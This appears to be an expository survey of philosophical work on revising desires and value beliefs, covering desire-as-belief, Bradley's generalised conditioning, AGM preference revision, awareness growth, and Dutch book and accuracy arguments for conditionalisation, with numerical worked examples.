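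Sometimes the dependence on her current state is welcome, since it seems reasonable for factual news to change which value claims she accepts. In one of Russell and Hawthorne's examples, three worlds with values 5, 10 and 15 are equally likely. A is true only in the middle one and B only in the other two, so both have desirability 10 and the agent rejects "A is better than B". If she then learns that the best world is not actual, B's desirability falls to 5 while A's stays at 10, so she can accept the sentence.

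This rule has considerable drawbacks, though. An agent who knows that the dam exists can never accept that its existence is good, however much she likes it. Repetition is also a problem. Suppose someone tells an agent, "The dam is good, and it is going ahead." She passes the test and then learns that the dam is going ahead. If he repeats the sentence, she fails the test and ends up in the absurd state, although he has said nothing new.

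The tests also do not allow the agent to be unsure about value. In any given state she either passes or fails, so she either fully accepts that the dam is good or completely rejects it. Lewis's equation was meant for people who are unsure, but here a desire of 1/2 has no matching degree of belief. She also cannot learn from anyone that something is good, since hearing it either leaves her state unchanged or makes it absurd. Russell and Hawthorne offer their models to show that the principles are consistent once order can matter, and do not claim that the models are realistic.

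Order can matter for another reason in the theories of belief revision associated with Peter Gärdenfors. In these theories, an agent who has accepted that there will be no dam can later accept that there will be one by giving up her earlier belief. Conditionalisation does not allow this, because a credence of 0 stays at 0. But this order-dependence is not enough to rescue the desire-as-belief thesis. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, Collins showed in 1988 that a non-numerical version of the thesis conflicts with plausible constraints on such revision.

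### Updating as an instruction

Dynamic semantics allows any rule that takes one state to another, so a sentence about value such as "The dam is good" could be an instruction to value the dam more, rather than a test. The agent would keep all her possible worlds and her credences in them, but raise the values of the worlds with a dam. Russell and Hawthorne don't develop this option, but it fits the ordinary idea that people can come to value something because someone persuades them it is good.

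Suppose that the agent starts with credence 1/2 in the dam and gives every world value 0. The instruction is to raise the value of each dam world by the same amount until the dam is 1 point more desirable than her overall situation. If she adds x to the dam worlds, V(A) rises by x and the desirability of her overall situation rises by x × C(A), so she needs

x = 1 / (1 − C(A)).

With credence 1/2 in the dam, she adds 2. If she first learns that a bank has approved the loan, and her credence in the dam rises to 0.9, she has to add 10. Her final values therefore depend on whether she heard about the loan before or after hearing that the dam was good. This is hard to justify, because the loan has nothing to do with how good the dam is. As her credence in the dam approaches 1, the amount she has to add grows without limit. If she is certain of the dam, no amount is enough, and she would have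 to reject the sentence, as she did when it was a test.

A more sensible instruction would be to add a fixed amount, say 2, whatever her credence in the dam. She could then hear about the loan before or after following it and end up with the same values, and she could accept that an existing dam is good. She would have to remember that she had already followed the instruction, so that she didn't add another 2 each time someone repeated the sentence.

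But the fixed instruction does not preserve Good News. For someone who is certain of the dam, adding 2 raises V(A) and the desirability of her overall situation equally. The principle can also fail when she is unsure. If the only remaining world with a dam also has an earthquake, worth −50, adding 2 does not make the dam good news. Here the fixed instruction seems right and Good News wrong, which weakens the case for giving up commutativity to save the principle.

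On either reading, the agent can go on conditionalising on plain facts, since Russell and Hawthorne allow commutativity to hold whenever both propositions are factual. But she gives up the idea that "the dam is good" divides worlds into those where it is true and those where it is false. To follow the fixed instruction, she then needs a number, and hearing that the dam is good does not tell her whether to add 2 points or 20.

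## Revising the values themselves

Conditionalisation cannot change the values of complete worlds, as an agent does when she adds 2 points to the value of every world with a dam. It also cannot raise a credence from 0, so if she was certain that a bridge would not collapse, conditionalising cannot lead her to believe that it has. And if she has never thought of a proposition, she has no credence in it to revise.

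### Jeffrey's rule applied to desires

In Jeffrey conditionalisation, the agent starts with new credences for the cells of a partition, and the rest of her credences follow. The matching idea for values is to start with new desirabilities for the cells. Jeffrey himself wrote little about changes of preference, and most of it is in his short note of 1977. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, extends Jeffrey's method to desirability and calls the result generalised conditioning. If the cells are E1, E2 and so on, the new desirability of X is

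V_new(X) = [V(X and E1) + V_new(E1) − V(E1)] × C_new(E1 | X) + [V(X and E2) + V_new(E2) − V(E2)] × C_new(E2 | X) + …

Each bracket is the old desirability of X within a cell plus the change in the desirability of the cell itself. The agent then averages the brackets, weighting each by her new credence in its cell given X. Her credences change by ordinary Jeffrey conditionalisation.

Suppose she is choosing between a concert, which will probably be loud, and a film, which probably won't be. Then an illness makes her sensitive to noise and lowers the value of any loud evening by 2.

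| | Credence that it is loud | Value if loud | Value if quiet | Desirability before | Desirability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 0.8 | 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Film | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |

The cells are "loud evening" and "quiet evening", and her credences stay the same. The concert's new desirability is therefore (3 − 2) × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.2, and the film's is (2 − 2) × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. She used to prefer the concert and now prefers the film.

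These figures keep the value of quiet evenings where it was. Bradley instead keeps the desirability of the tautology fixed. If she thought the two outings equally likely, the desirability of her overall situation has fallen from 2.4 to 1.5, so on his scale she must add 0.9 to everything. The concert then has desirability 2.1 and the film 2.7, so the film is still better by 0.6. She would also have the same preferences if the illness had raised the value of quiet evenings by 2 and left loud ones alone. The rule determines how her options compare after the illness, but whether loudness got worse or quiet got better depends on the choice of scale.

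The rule has content because it assumes that conditional desirabilities stay fixed. A loud concert was 1 point better than a loud film before the illness, and it still is. Bradley thinks this assumption favours his re-zeroed measure of conditional desirability. In his example, someone decides to get fit and warms to the idea of a long walk to work. She is no keener than before to phone her mother, supposing she takes the walk. If the conditional desirability of the call were the desirability of the walk and the call together, it would have risen when the walk became more attractive. Bradley concludes that this simpler measure is wrong. But its supporters could state the same assumption by saying that differences within each cell stay fixed, a claim whose truth doesn't depend on the scale.

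The assumption can also fail. If the illness made electric guitars painful but left brass bands tolerable, some differences in value among loud evenings would change, and she would have to divide the loud evenings into smaller cells. In the extreme case, every cell is a single world, and the rule adds nothing to the new values she started with.

Bradley proves that if an agent's desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, and her preferences on the supposition of each cell stay the same, then consistency requires her to revise by generalised conditioning. The rule can therefore show that she has made a mistake if she accepts that loud evenings are now 2 points worse, changes nothing else and still prefers the concert. It gives her no reason to think that loudness should have kept its value. The revision can also be reversed, as long as no cell's credence falls to 0. If she recovers, she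 can add the 2 points back and return to her old preferences.

### Whether a change of taste is really new information

Bradley distinguishes preference changes that come from beliefs from those that come from tastes, and he develops his rule only for the former. For these changes, he adds the principle that new credences in the cells should not change the cells' relative desirability. For example, he would much rather teach an advanced course in decision theory than an introductory one in logic, and a rumour about what the head of department has planned should not affect the strength of that preference. The concert example uses his formula without this principle, because the illness changed the relative value of loud and quiet evenings.

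New beliefs can reverse a preference without any change of taste, as the news about Bob did in the party example. Bradley distinguishes two ways this happens. News can change what someone expects an outcome to involve, as when Bradley warms to a lunch invitation on learning that his friend will serve pizza and not lasagne. It can also change how good an outcome would be without making it more or less likely. Bradley has hay fever and hopes to eat indoors, but when he learns that the pollen count is low, he hopes to eat outside. The pollen count doesn't affect where his friend will put the table, but it does affect how pleasant it would be to sit there.

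Even making a decision can look like losing a desire. Wolfgang Spohn and Ethan Bolker put this problem to Jeffrey, who replied in his 1977 note. If an agent decides to go for a swim and becomes certain that she will, the swim is no longer good news on the re-zeroed scale, just as surviving the day was not. She seems to have become indifferent to what she decided to do. Bradley answers that, as long as both options are possible, the swim is still better than staying at home by as much as before, so her confidence does not undermine her reason for going.

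Economists and political scientists commonly assume that every change in what people choose is of this informational kind, and that their fundamental preferences never change. The concert example can be made to fit this assumption. Suppose the agent always had different preferences for sickness and for health. Given that she is well, the concert has desirability 2.8 and the film 2. Given that she is ill, the concert has desirability 1.2 and the film 1.8. If her credence in falling ill was 0.01, the concert's desirability was 0.99 × 2.8 + 0.01 × 1.2 = 2.784, which rounds to 2.8. When she falls ill, she conditionalises and comes to prefer the film, but the value she assigns to each world stays the same.

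The numbers after the illness are the same on both accounts, so the difference must be in what she wanted earlier. Bradley points out that a conditional attitude is the agent's present attitude on the supposition that something is true, which may differ from the attitude she will have if she learns that it is true. While she was well, we could have asked her which outing she preferred for an evening when she was ill. If she preferred the film, the illness only gave her information, but if she preferred the concert even though she understood what noise would be like for her, her values have changed.

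By this test, the drinker's values changed after her first drink. She now wants a second, but when sober she preferred to stop at one, even on the supposition that she had already had it. Someone who thinks that tastes never change could reply that she always valued a second drink highly in a certain mood, and has now learned that she is in that mood. But when sober, she would have denied valuing it that way. Without some check on her earlier attitudes, the claim that all changes of taste come from new information would be compatible with anything she did.

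*A model of non-informational preference change* treats preference changes caused by experience, or by psychological changes other than learning, as a separate kind. It represents alternatives as points in a space with many dimensions, only some of which affect the agent's preferences. For example, a person may have judged concerts by the music alone until an illness made loudness matter to her as well. Her preferences can then change even though she already knew how loud each concert would be. She has drawn no inference, so she cannot have reasoned badly.

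A single experience can also do both. Bradley mentions learning the effects of alcohol by drinking too much of it, and learning that there is a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it. His rule for learning covers only the changes in belief and desire that follow from the fact learned, but such experiences may also cause changes that do not.

### Revising a ranking

Generalised conditioning requires a number for everything the agent cares about. The AGM approach to belief revision, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, works without numbers. In AGM, an agent who accepts a claim that conflicts with her beliefs gives up no more of them than she has to. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) applies this approach to preferences.

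Haret and Wallner's agent starts with a ranking and receives a new preference that she has to accept. It may come from a moral commitment, for instance, or a wish to have different preferences. They leave its source open because they want to know what else should change once she has accepted it.

In the picnic example, the agent ranks Alder Park above Buckeye Park and Buckeye above Cedar Park. Suppose she promises an elderly neighbour, who finds Cedar easier to reach than Alder, that she will rank Cedar above Alder. If she adds this ranking to her old preferences, her preferences form a cycle, so she has to give up at least one of them.

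| What she keeps from the old ranking | Her new preferences |
|---|---|
| Alder above Buckeye | Cedar, then Alder, then Buckeye |
| Buckeye above Cedar | Buckeye, then Cedar, then Alder |
| neither | Cedar above Alder, with Buckeye unranked |

Haret and Wallner propose that she rank the comparisons by importance. She starts with the new preference and everything in the old ranking that does not conflict with it. She then goes through the disputed comparisons from most to least important, adding each one unless it would complete a circle. If two comparisons are equally important, she adds both or neither. For example, if ranking Alder above Buckeye matters more to her than ranking Buckeye above Cedar, she ends up with the first row of the table.

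They also state four postulates for any method of revision. The first requires the result to consist of the new preference, some of the old comparisons between neighbours in the ranking, and whatever follows from these, and to contain no cycles. This rules out ranking Cedar above both other parks while no longer ranking Alder above Buckeye. Her only reason to rank Cedar above Buckeye would be that she ranks Cedar above Alder and Alder above Buckeye, and she has given up the second of these.

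The second postulate requires her to keep every comparison that is not part of a circle. The last two apply when she receives two new preferences. If she revises her ranking to fit one of them and can then add the other without creating a circle, the result should be the same as if she had revised by both at once. This makes her choices stable, because if she keeps one comparison and gives up another when they conflict, she should not do the reverse merely because she has received further preferences.

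The last two postulates need an exception. Suppose her old ranking has a fourth park, Dogwood, at the bottom, and she cares most about keeping Alder above Buckeye and least about keeping Cedar above Dogwood. If she has to put Dogwood above Alder, she gives up only the least important comparison and gets Dogwood, Alder, Buckeye, Cedar. If she also has to put Cedar above Alder, she can no longer keep both Alder above Buckeye and Buckeye above Cedar. She gives up Buckeye above Cedar, which lets her restore the less important comparison, Cedar above Dogwood, and gets Cedar, Dogwood, Alder, Buckeye. Haret and Wallner therefore apply these postulates only when the two new preferences are "coordinated", which means roughly that the second does not rule out a combination of old comparisons that the first allowed.

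With this restriction, they prove a representation theorem. Every method that follows a ranking of comparisons satisfies the four postulates, and every method that satisfies the postulates gives the same results as following some such ranking. An observer can work out the ranking by giving the agent new preferences that force her to drop one of two comparisons and seeing which she drops.

The theorem does not single out a correct ranking of comparisons. An agent can satisfy the postulates by treating all comparisons as equally important or by always keeping those nearest the top. She also cannot use the postulates to reject a foolish new preference, because the first postulate requires her to accept it. The postulates do rule out some patterns of revision. For example, if she starts from the same ranking twice, she cannot give up her preference for Buckeye over Cedar to keep her preference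 for Alder over Buckeye one time and do the opposite the other time.

A ranking also leaves out how strong her preferences are. If she ends up ranking Cedar first, Alder second and Buckeye third, that does not settle whether she would rather have Alder for certain or an even chance of Cedar or Buckeye. To choose, she has to find new desirabilities that fit the ranking, and many different sets of them will.

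Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, compares Bradley's rule with an earlier AGM-style model by Sven Ove Hansson. In both, some preferences change and the agent revises others to stay consistent. His criticisms of the Bayesian model include that it is unrealistic and that it neglects an important way in which preferences change. The first criticism seems fair, since few people could supply the numbers in Bradley's formula. But Haret and Wallner's agent needs to know which of her comparisons matter most, and people may not have settled views about that either.

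### Observations that create indifference

AGM ideas also apply to preferences between bets. *Conditioning Accept-Desirability Models in the Context of AGM-like Belief Change* (Coussement, De Cooman and De Vos, 2025) describes an agent by the uncertain rewards she accepts and those she rejects, though she can leave some undecided. When she observes an event, she becomes indifferent between any two rewards that differ only in cases where the event does not occur.

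For example, suppose there are two bets on where the picnic is. Each pays 4 if the picnic is in Alder and costs 8 if it is in Buckeye. If it is in Cedar, the first bet pays 10 and the second costs 10. With the original credences of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the first bet is worth 6.4 and the second −5.6. Once the agent learns "not Cedar", the two bets have the same payoffs in every case she still thinks possible.

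To decide whether to accept a bet now, she asks whether she would have accepted it earlier, knowing that it would be called off if the picnic was in Cedar. Each bet would then have had an expected value of 0.3 × 4 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.4, so she accepts both. She would also accept both if she conditionalised, since each would have an expected value of 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 8 = 1. Coussement and colleagues show that their rule agrees with Bayesian conditioning whenever the agent has precise credences.

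An observation brings about the new indifference, and a gain of 4 units is worth as much to the agent afterwards as before, so the indifference is not a change of taste. This rule also gives more grounds for criticism than Bradley's or Haret and Wallner's, because the agent's earlier attitudes and the event together determine her new attitudes. If she now rejects either bet, she has made a mistake by the standard of the rule.

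Two of the AGM axioms can fail when the agent leaves some rewards undecided. They require that, if an observation is consistent with her present attitudes, she simply add it and draw the consequences. Coussement and colleagues give counterexamples, which they trace to dilation, where new evidence makes an agent's credences less precise. For instance, someone may be sure that a coin is fair but have no opinion about an unrelated claim in astronomy. If she learns that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, she may no longer have a definite credence in heads.

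All the axioms do hold for agents with full conditional probabilities, who have credences conditional even on propositions to which they give credence 0. When the bridge collapses, such an agent can give up her earlier certainty and adopt her credences conditional on the collapse, but only if she had those conditional credences beforehand.

### Considering something new

Someone who has never thought of a possibility has no credences conditional on it. In Vallinder (2018), *Bayesian Variations*, an agent is aware of a proposition if she can entertain it, and awareness growth happens when she entertains one for the first time. A conversation, a novel or an idle thought can trigger this growth without being evidence for anything.

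The best-known rule for awareness growth, often called reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between old credences fixed. Suppose an agent knows of two moral theories. She gives a credence of 0.6 to the first, on which only total welfare matters, and 0.4 to the second, on which wild places have a value of their own. Then she hears of a third, on which nobody may drive people from their homes, and gives it 0.25. This leaves 0.75 for the other two, which get 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, so the first is still one and a half times as likely as the second. If she later rules out the third, conditionalisation takes her back to 0.6 and 0.4, which explains the rule's name.

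Her desires can change as well. Suppose the dam has value 1 on the welfare theory and 0 on the other two, and she thinks that whether the council builds it has no bearing on which theory is right. Her desire for the dam falls from 0.6 to 0.45, although she has learned nothing about the dam or the valley. If the third theory had favoured the dam as strongly as the first, her desire would have risen to 0.70. The change comes from adding new worlds and giving them values. Her tastes haven't changed, since every world she had already considered keeps its value.

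These calculations assign probabilities to moral theories. Vallinder examines three standard arguments that credences should obey the probability axioms. The first derives credences from rational preferences, the second shows that violating the axioms can lead to sure losses, and the third shows that violating them makes credences less accurate than they could be. He finds that the arguments largely carry over to moral claims, if such claims can be true or false. The argument from preferences is less convincing here, because it implies that we can always compare amounts of value across moral theories. The dam figures rely on such a comparison, since they treat a point of value on the welfare theory as equal to a point on the others.

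The ratio rule does not determine how much credence the new theory should get, so 0.01 and 0.9 are as acceptable as 0.25. The result also depends on how the agent classifies the new theory. If it is a rival to the other two and gets 0.25, credence in the theory about wild places drops from 0.4 to 0.30. If it is a new version of the welfare theory, the two versions share the original 0.6, and the theory about wild places keeps its 0.4.

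Sometimes the ratio should change. Suppose the agent accepted the welfare theory mainly because it explained why it is wrong to let people go hungry, and the new theory explains this equally well without having consequences she dislikes. She should then take most of the new theory's credence from the welfare theory. She has found that her reasons for the welfare theory support the new one at least as well, though she has received no evidence in the ordinary sense.

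She could try to prepare by reserving some credence, say 0.25, for "some theory I have not thought of". When she learns of the third theory, she can move credence to it from the reserve. But until then she has to decide how desirable the dam is if some unknown theory is true, and she has little basis for deciding.

Vallinder uses awareness growth to give a Bayesian account of reflective equilibrium, a method in ethics in which people adjust general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit. He argues that a probabilistic theory can accommodate this method only if it allows for awareness growth. This is plausible, because someone looking for a principle to explain her judgements often has to formulate one she has never considered. Since the rational constraints on awareness growth are much weaker than those on conditionalisation, he concludes that those on seeking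 reflective equilibrium are correspondingly weak.

The probability axioms constrain an agent's credences only weakly, but they can still require her to change them. Suppose she has credence 0.2 that flooding this valley would be wrong. She then thinks of the principle that it is always wrong to flood a valley where people live, and finds it attractive enough to give it credence 0.25. People live in this valley, so the principle implies that flooding it is wrong, and her credence in that judgement cannot coherently be lower than her credence in the principle. She must become more confident of the judgement or less confident of the principle, but the axioms do not determine which.

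The ratio rule does determine it. The principle only divides a possibility she had already considered, that flooding this valley is wrong, into cases where the principle holds and cases where it does not. Her credence in the judgement therefore stays at 0.2, and her credence in the principle can be no higher. If she always followed the rule, thinking of a principle could never by itself correct her judgement about a case. People who seek reflective equilibrium want principles to be able to correct such judgements, so they have a reason to reject the rule even though it would give them firmer guidance.

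## What limits a change that is not conditionalisation

When the official says that "A or A°" is true, the agent's desire for the dam stays at 1/2, but conditionalisation raises her credence in A° to 2/3, so the two no longer match. Deciding beforehand to hold that credence at 1/2 would not restore the match, because her remaining credence of 1/2 would have to go to the dam being built and being bad. Her desire would then fall below 1/2 unless she became certain that the dam was going ahead. Most Bayesians would also call the plan irrational, and they have two main arguments, one about money and one about accuracy.

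### A plan that loses money

Lewis gave up the desire-as-belief thesis but kept conditionalisation, for which he had written a betting argument in 1972 as a course handout. Paul Teller published the argument in 1973 with Lewis's permission, and Lewis's own version appeared in *Why conditionalize?* (Lewis 1999). The argument takes an agent's credence in a proposition to be the price at which she would either buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the proposition is true. It also assumes that she will accept several bets together if she finds each of them acceptable.

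Let E be "A or A°", so that C(E) is 3/4. A bookmaker who knows the agent's plan can proceed as follows.

1. Before the official answers, he sells her a bet on A° for 2/3 of a dollar, with her money back if E is false. She accepts because 2/3 is her credence in A° given E. The deal is equivalent to two ordinary bets, one that pays $1 if A° is true and costs 1/2, and one that pays 2/3 if E is false and costs 1/6.
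2. They both wait for the answer.
3. If the official says yes, the bookmaker buys a bet on A° from her for 1/2, which is now her price.

If the answer is no, she gets her money back. If it is yes, she has bought at 2/3 and sold at 1/2, so she has lost 1/6 whether or not the dam is good. To make the loss certain, the bookmaker also sells her, at the start, a bet that pays 1/6 if E is true. She pays 3/4 of 1/6, or 1/8, for it.

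| | Official says no | Says yes, A° false | Says yes, A° true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on A° at 2/3, refunded after "no" | 0 | −2/3 | +1/3 |
| Sale of a bet on A° at 1/2 | no sale | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| Side bet on E at 1/8 | −1/8 | +1/24 | +1/24 |
| Total | −1/8 | −1/8 | −1/8 |

Lewis thinks the loss from such a plan matters because it shows that the agent has contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, not because she might meet a bookmaker, since she could refuse to deal with him. By her present prices, a bet on A° that is void unless E is true is worth 2/3, but by her plan it is worth 1/2.

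The bookmaker must not win by knowing more than she does. If he found out before her that the dam was going ahead, he could make money from her however rational she was. The argument therefore applies only to propositions that fully describe the courses of experience she might have. He also has to know whether her new credence will be above or below 2/3, and if she doesn't know this herself, he again needs to know more than she does. Lewis grants this but replies that an agent who cannot tell how a given experience would change her beliefs is irrational in a different way.

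### Bets on goodness

Unlike a bet on tomorrow's rain, a bet on whether a dam is good may never be settled. The argument can still apply to A°, because the bookmaker's profit doesn't depend on anyone finding out whether the dam is good. He sells one bet on A° and buys another, and the two cancel, so only the official's answer has to become known.

The argument does need her prices to express her credences. If she thinks nobody will ever pay out on a bet on A°, the bet is worth nothing to her, however confident she is that the dam is good. In the dam example, she can expect the official to settle the bet, because she trusts him completely and he knows the answer. Real people would have to use some substitute, such as the verdict of a public inquiry, and their prices would then measure their confidence in the verdict.

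Even an infallible judge would not always help. Suppose someone gives credence 1/2 to an ascetic theory on which money is worth nothing. She should pay nothing for a bet that pays $1 if the theory is true, because she would win only if the dollar had no value. So betting prices are a poor guide to credences about value, for much the same reason that they are a poor guide to credences about hyperinflation. Lewis's diagnosis is harder to escape, because anyone who treats A° as true or false, and can make sense of a bet on it, has contradictory opinions if she plans to hold her credence at 1/2.

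Most remedies for Lewis's problem are not vulnerable to the argument, because they keep conditionalisation. An agent still conditionalises her credences if she keeps values in a separate state, equates desire with a conditional belief or measures desire causally, or if the content of "good" changes for her. In the last case, a bookmaker could sell her a bet on "the dam is good" and buy one back in the same words after the official's answer, but the second bet would be about a different proposition. In the version with the coin, there is a world where the dam is not built but would have been good, and the coin lands tails. There she pays $2/3 for the first bet and collects $1 on it, then receives $1/2 for the second and owes nothing on it, so she gains $5/6, not counting the side bet.

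A bookmaker can exploit someone who uses imaging to learn from evidence. When the agent in the picnic example hears "not Cedar", imaging puts her credence in Buckeye at 0.7, although her earlier credence in Buckeye given "not Cedar" was 0.25. A bookmaker who knew this in advance would buy the refundable bet from her at 0.25 before the news and sell her the ordinary one at 0.7 after it.

### The argument from accuracy

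Some changes of moral belief are recognisably faulty even though they are hard to bet on. Gallow (2019), in *Learning and Value Change*, describes Daniel, a partisan Democrat who agrees that a politician's party is irrelevant to whether the politician's action was wrong. Yet when a Democrat is caught in a scandal, Daniel concludes that the action was permissible, and when a Republican is caught, he concludes that it was wrong. He cannot be conditionalising, because his credence that the action was wrong is the same given either party as it is without that information. Gallow adds that Daniel would be no more rational if all his verdicts happened to be true.

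The second defence of conditionalisation concerns the accuracy of credences. In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) assign an agent an epistemic utility that depends on her credences and on the actual state of the world. They prove that, under certain conditions, conditionalising is the only way of updating that maximises her expected epistemic utility.

A simple measure penalises a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. Before the official answers, the agent can compare plans for her credence in A° after a yes. If she plans to have credence x, her expected penalty in the worlds where he says yes is

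1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/4 × x².

The first weight is her credence that he says yes and A° is true, and the second is her credence that he says yes and A° is false. The total is 3/16 if x is 1/2, and it reaches its minimum of 1/6 if x is 2/3. If he says no, A° is certainly false, so a credence of 0 in A° has no penalty.

This argument suits beliefs about value better than the argument about bets does, because it requires A° to be true or false in each world but doesn't require anyone to discover which. An expressivist who denies that A° has a truth value cannot use it. It also does not apply to the agent's values for complete worlds, unless those values are supposed to be accurate about something.

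The proof that conditionalisation always does best requires a strictly proper measure of accuracy, one on which every coherent agent expects her own credences to be more accurate than any others. If the penalty for inaccuracy were the plain distance from the truth, someone with credence 2/3 in A° would expect to do best by raising it to 1.

Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, identifies two further assumptions. The propositions the agent might learn must form a partition, and she must be certain that whatever she learns is true. The official's yes-or-no answer satisfies both. But suppose he instead says "A and A°" if both are true, and only "A or A°" if exactly one is. These statements overlap, because the first entails the second, so they do not form a partition.

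If she hears only "at least one" and conditionalises on those words, her credence in A° is 2/3. But he would have said more if both had been true, so only "dam, not good" and "no dam, would have been good" remain, and her credence in A° should be 1/2. Schoenfield proves that, in general, one maximises expected accuracy by conditionalising on the proposition that one has learned P, rather than on P itself. Lewis's insistence on the full course of experience leads to the same answer here. This answer does not help the desire-as-belief thesis, because the only dam left is a bad one, so her desire for it is 0 while her credence in A° is 1/2.

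Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, defend the rule by dominance, which is a stronger comparison than expected accuracy. One option dominates another if it is more accurate however the world turns out. To illustrate this with the dam case, we add the penalties for the agent's credences before and after the answer. She starts with 1/2 in A° and 3/4 in E, and plans to have 1/2 in A° after a yes. Had she started with 0.46 in A° and 0.77 in E, and planned to have 0.54 in A° after a yes, her total penalty would have been lower in every case: 0.556 instead of 0.5625 after a yes, whether or not the dam was good, and 0.8045 instead of 0.8125 after a no. These figures were calculated for this report, and other credences would also illustrate the point.

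### Learning as a change in what one cares about

Gallow objects that Greaves and Wallace show only that it is rational to plan to conditionalise. A smoker may plan to refuse the next cigarette and still be disposed to accept it. When the evidence arrives, a different choice looks more accurate than the planned one, and someone who cares only about accuracy then has no reason to carry out the plan.

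Suppose the official has just said yes and the agent has not yet revised her credences. By her old credences, the expected penalty is 1/4 if she leaves A° at 1/2 and 5/18 if she moves it to 2/3. So revising looks like a mistake unless she disregards the worlds in which he says no. But if accuracy is supposed to be all she cares about, she may not disregard those worlds merely because they conflict with her evidence.

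Gallow explains conditionalising as the result of a change in the agent's values. On this account, learning E makes it rational for her to stop valuing accuracy in worlds where E is false, even though she still thinks them likely. Every credence then scores the same in those worlds, so only the worlds where he says yes count in the formula above, and she moves to 2/3. On the usual view, she stops taking account of accuracy in worlds where E is false because she has become certain of E.

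Gallow compares this with other experiences that make a change of values rational. Tasting Vegemite can give someone a reason to value or disvalue food that contains it, and it would be irrational to value abstract art less after a splendid experience with a Jackson Pollock. He says the agent should stop caring about worlds she still thinks likely because she has learned they are not actual. This is reasonable, but it moves the demand to respect evidence from her beliefs to her values. Gallow accepts this, and he gives no general account of which experiences justify which changes.

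That gap matters for value-laden credences. Suppose that, after the answer, the agent also comes to care twice as much about being accurate in the world with a bad dam, perhaps because mistakes there would do so much harm. The weight on x² in the formula doubles to 1/2, and the best value of x is then 1/2, the credence she had planned to keep. The engineer's inflated credence in a dam burst could arise in the same way. Gallow's derivation excludes both cases only by assuming that the experience makes no other change in epistemic values rational. He needs a reason for that assumption, and the natural one is that the harm a mistake would do is not evidence about the dam.

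The details of the rule matter, as an alternative from Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew shows. They suggested that the agent should first require certainty in her evidence, and then choose whichever credences her old self expects to be most accurate. On one popular measure of accuracy, this adds the same amount to her credence in every surviving world. After "not Cedar", Alder goes from 0.3 to 0.6 and Buckeye from 0.1 to 0.4. If she had distinguished a wet Buckeye picnic from a dry one, with credence 0.05 each, Alder and Buckeye would both have ended at 0.5. Gallow rejects the rule because of results like these, which seem hard to defend.

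### Changing one's mind without a rule

In *Against conditionalization*, Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos (1990) oppose the requirement to conditionalise and the betting arguments for it. One objection to those arguments is that an agent needs only arithmetic to avoid the loss. When the bookmaker offers 1/2 for a bet on A°, she can see that selling would guarantee a loss on what she has already bought, and decline. Lewis would answer that her opinions still contradict each other even if she loses nothing.

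His answer works against someone with a plan, but it is much weaker against someone who had no plan and has thought again. A woman who buys shares on Monday, reconsiders the company's prospects overnight and sells the shares for less on Tuesday has lost money, but she never held two opinions at once about what they were worth. Unless changing one's mind is always a fault, the betting argument counts against policies of not conditionalising but not against unplanned changes.

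Conditionalisation also cannot apply to some experiences, such as hearing the muffled voicemail about the picnic. *Superconditioning* (2024) explains that the rule requires propositions that fully capture what the agent learns, and the listener learned no such proposition from the voicemail. Schwarz discusses a similar case, an agent with an imperfect temperature sensor, and reports that Isaacs and Russell (2023) have proved that some ways of updating when no evidence is certain also maximise expected accuracy. The argument from accuracy therefore supports some other ways of updating as well as conditionalisation.

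Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, objects to a different feature of the rule, that it keeps credences conditional on E fixed. He thinks this is wrong when someone who learns E also changes her view of what makes E true. If the official smiles with relief as he says yes, the agent may suspect that E is true because the dam is good, and raise her credence in A° above 2/3. A defender of conditionalisation can say that the smile is part of her evidence, which is right in principle, but she may have had no earlier credence about how officials smile.

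Jeffrey called his position radical probabilism. On this view, the agent need not be able to state a proposition she has learned, and no formula determines her new credences. A condition on her expectations does limit them. If she regards a coming change as learning, her present credence should equal the average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. In a stronger form of the condition, her present credence in X, conditional on her coming to have credence r in X by learning, should be r.

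The plan to hold A° at 1/2 violates the condition. She expects to have credence 1/2 with probability 3/4 and credence 0 with probability 1/4, so the average is 3/8. This is 1/8 less than her present credence, and 1/8 is also the amount she lost to the bookmaker. If she conditionalises, the average is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, which equals her present credence.

An agent who satisfies the condition also expects her credence in a proposition to settle down in the long run rather than swing back and forth for ever. If she satisfies the stronger form of the condition, she also expects about 70 per cent of the propositions to which she will give credence 0.7 to be true. So an agent who knows that she thinks better of the dam on sunny days than on dull ones cannot regard both the rise and the fall in her opinion as learning, unless she thinks the weather is evidence about the dam.

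However, these constraints are permissive. Someone who kept all her credences whatever the official said would satisfy them. They also depend on which changes she regards as learning. If she knows that a drug will make her certain that the dam is good, she should not become certain now, because she does not trust the change it will cause. Radical probabilism mostly leaves her to judge which changes to trust. It seems to describe how people revise their opinions about value better than strict conditionalisation does, but to protect them much less from revising those opinions badly.

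### Foreseen and unforeseen changes of value

The condition applies directly to beliefs about value. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 that it would be wrong to flood the valley and is about to read a book on the ethics of wild places. She thinks there is a 3/4 chance that she will finish it with credence 0.8 and a 1/4 chance that she will finish it with credence 0.2, so her expected credence is 0.65. If she thinks the book will teach her something, she should already be at 0.65. If she stays at 0.5, she must regard at least part of the book's expected effect as mere persuasion.

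Requiring the same of desires would be a mistake. In Price's example, the death of his Aunt Agatha has desirability 2/3 for him. If he learns whether there will be a recession, its desirability will become 0 or 1. He thinks these equally likely, so the expected value is 1/2. This is lower than the present 2/3, even though he conditionalises throughout and his values for worlds never change. The present figure differs because it weights the two cases by how likely they are given her death. The causal measure does not drift in this way, because it averages fixed values and changes linearly with his credences.

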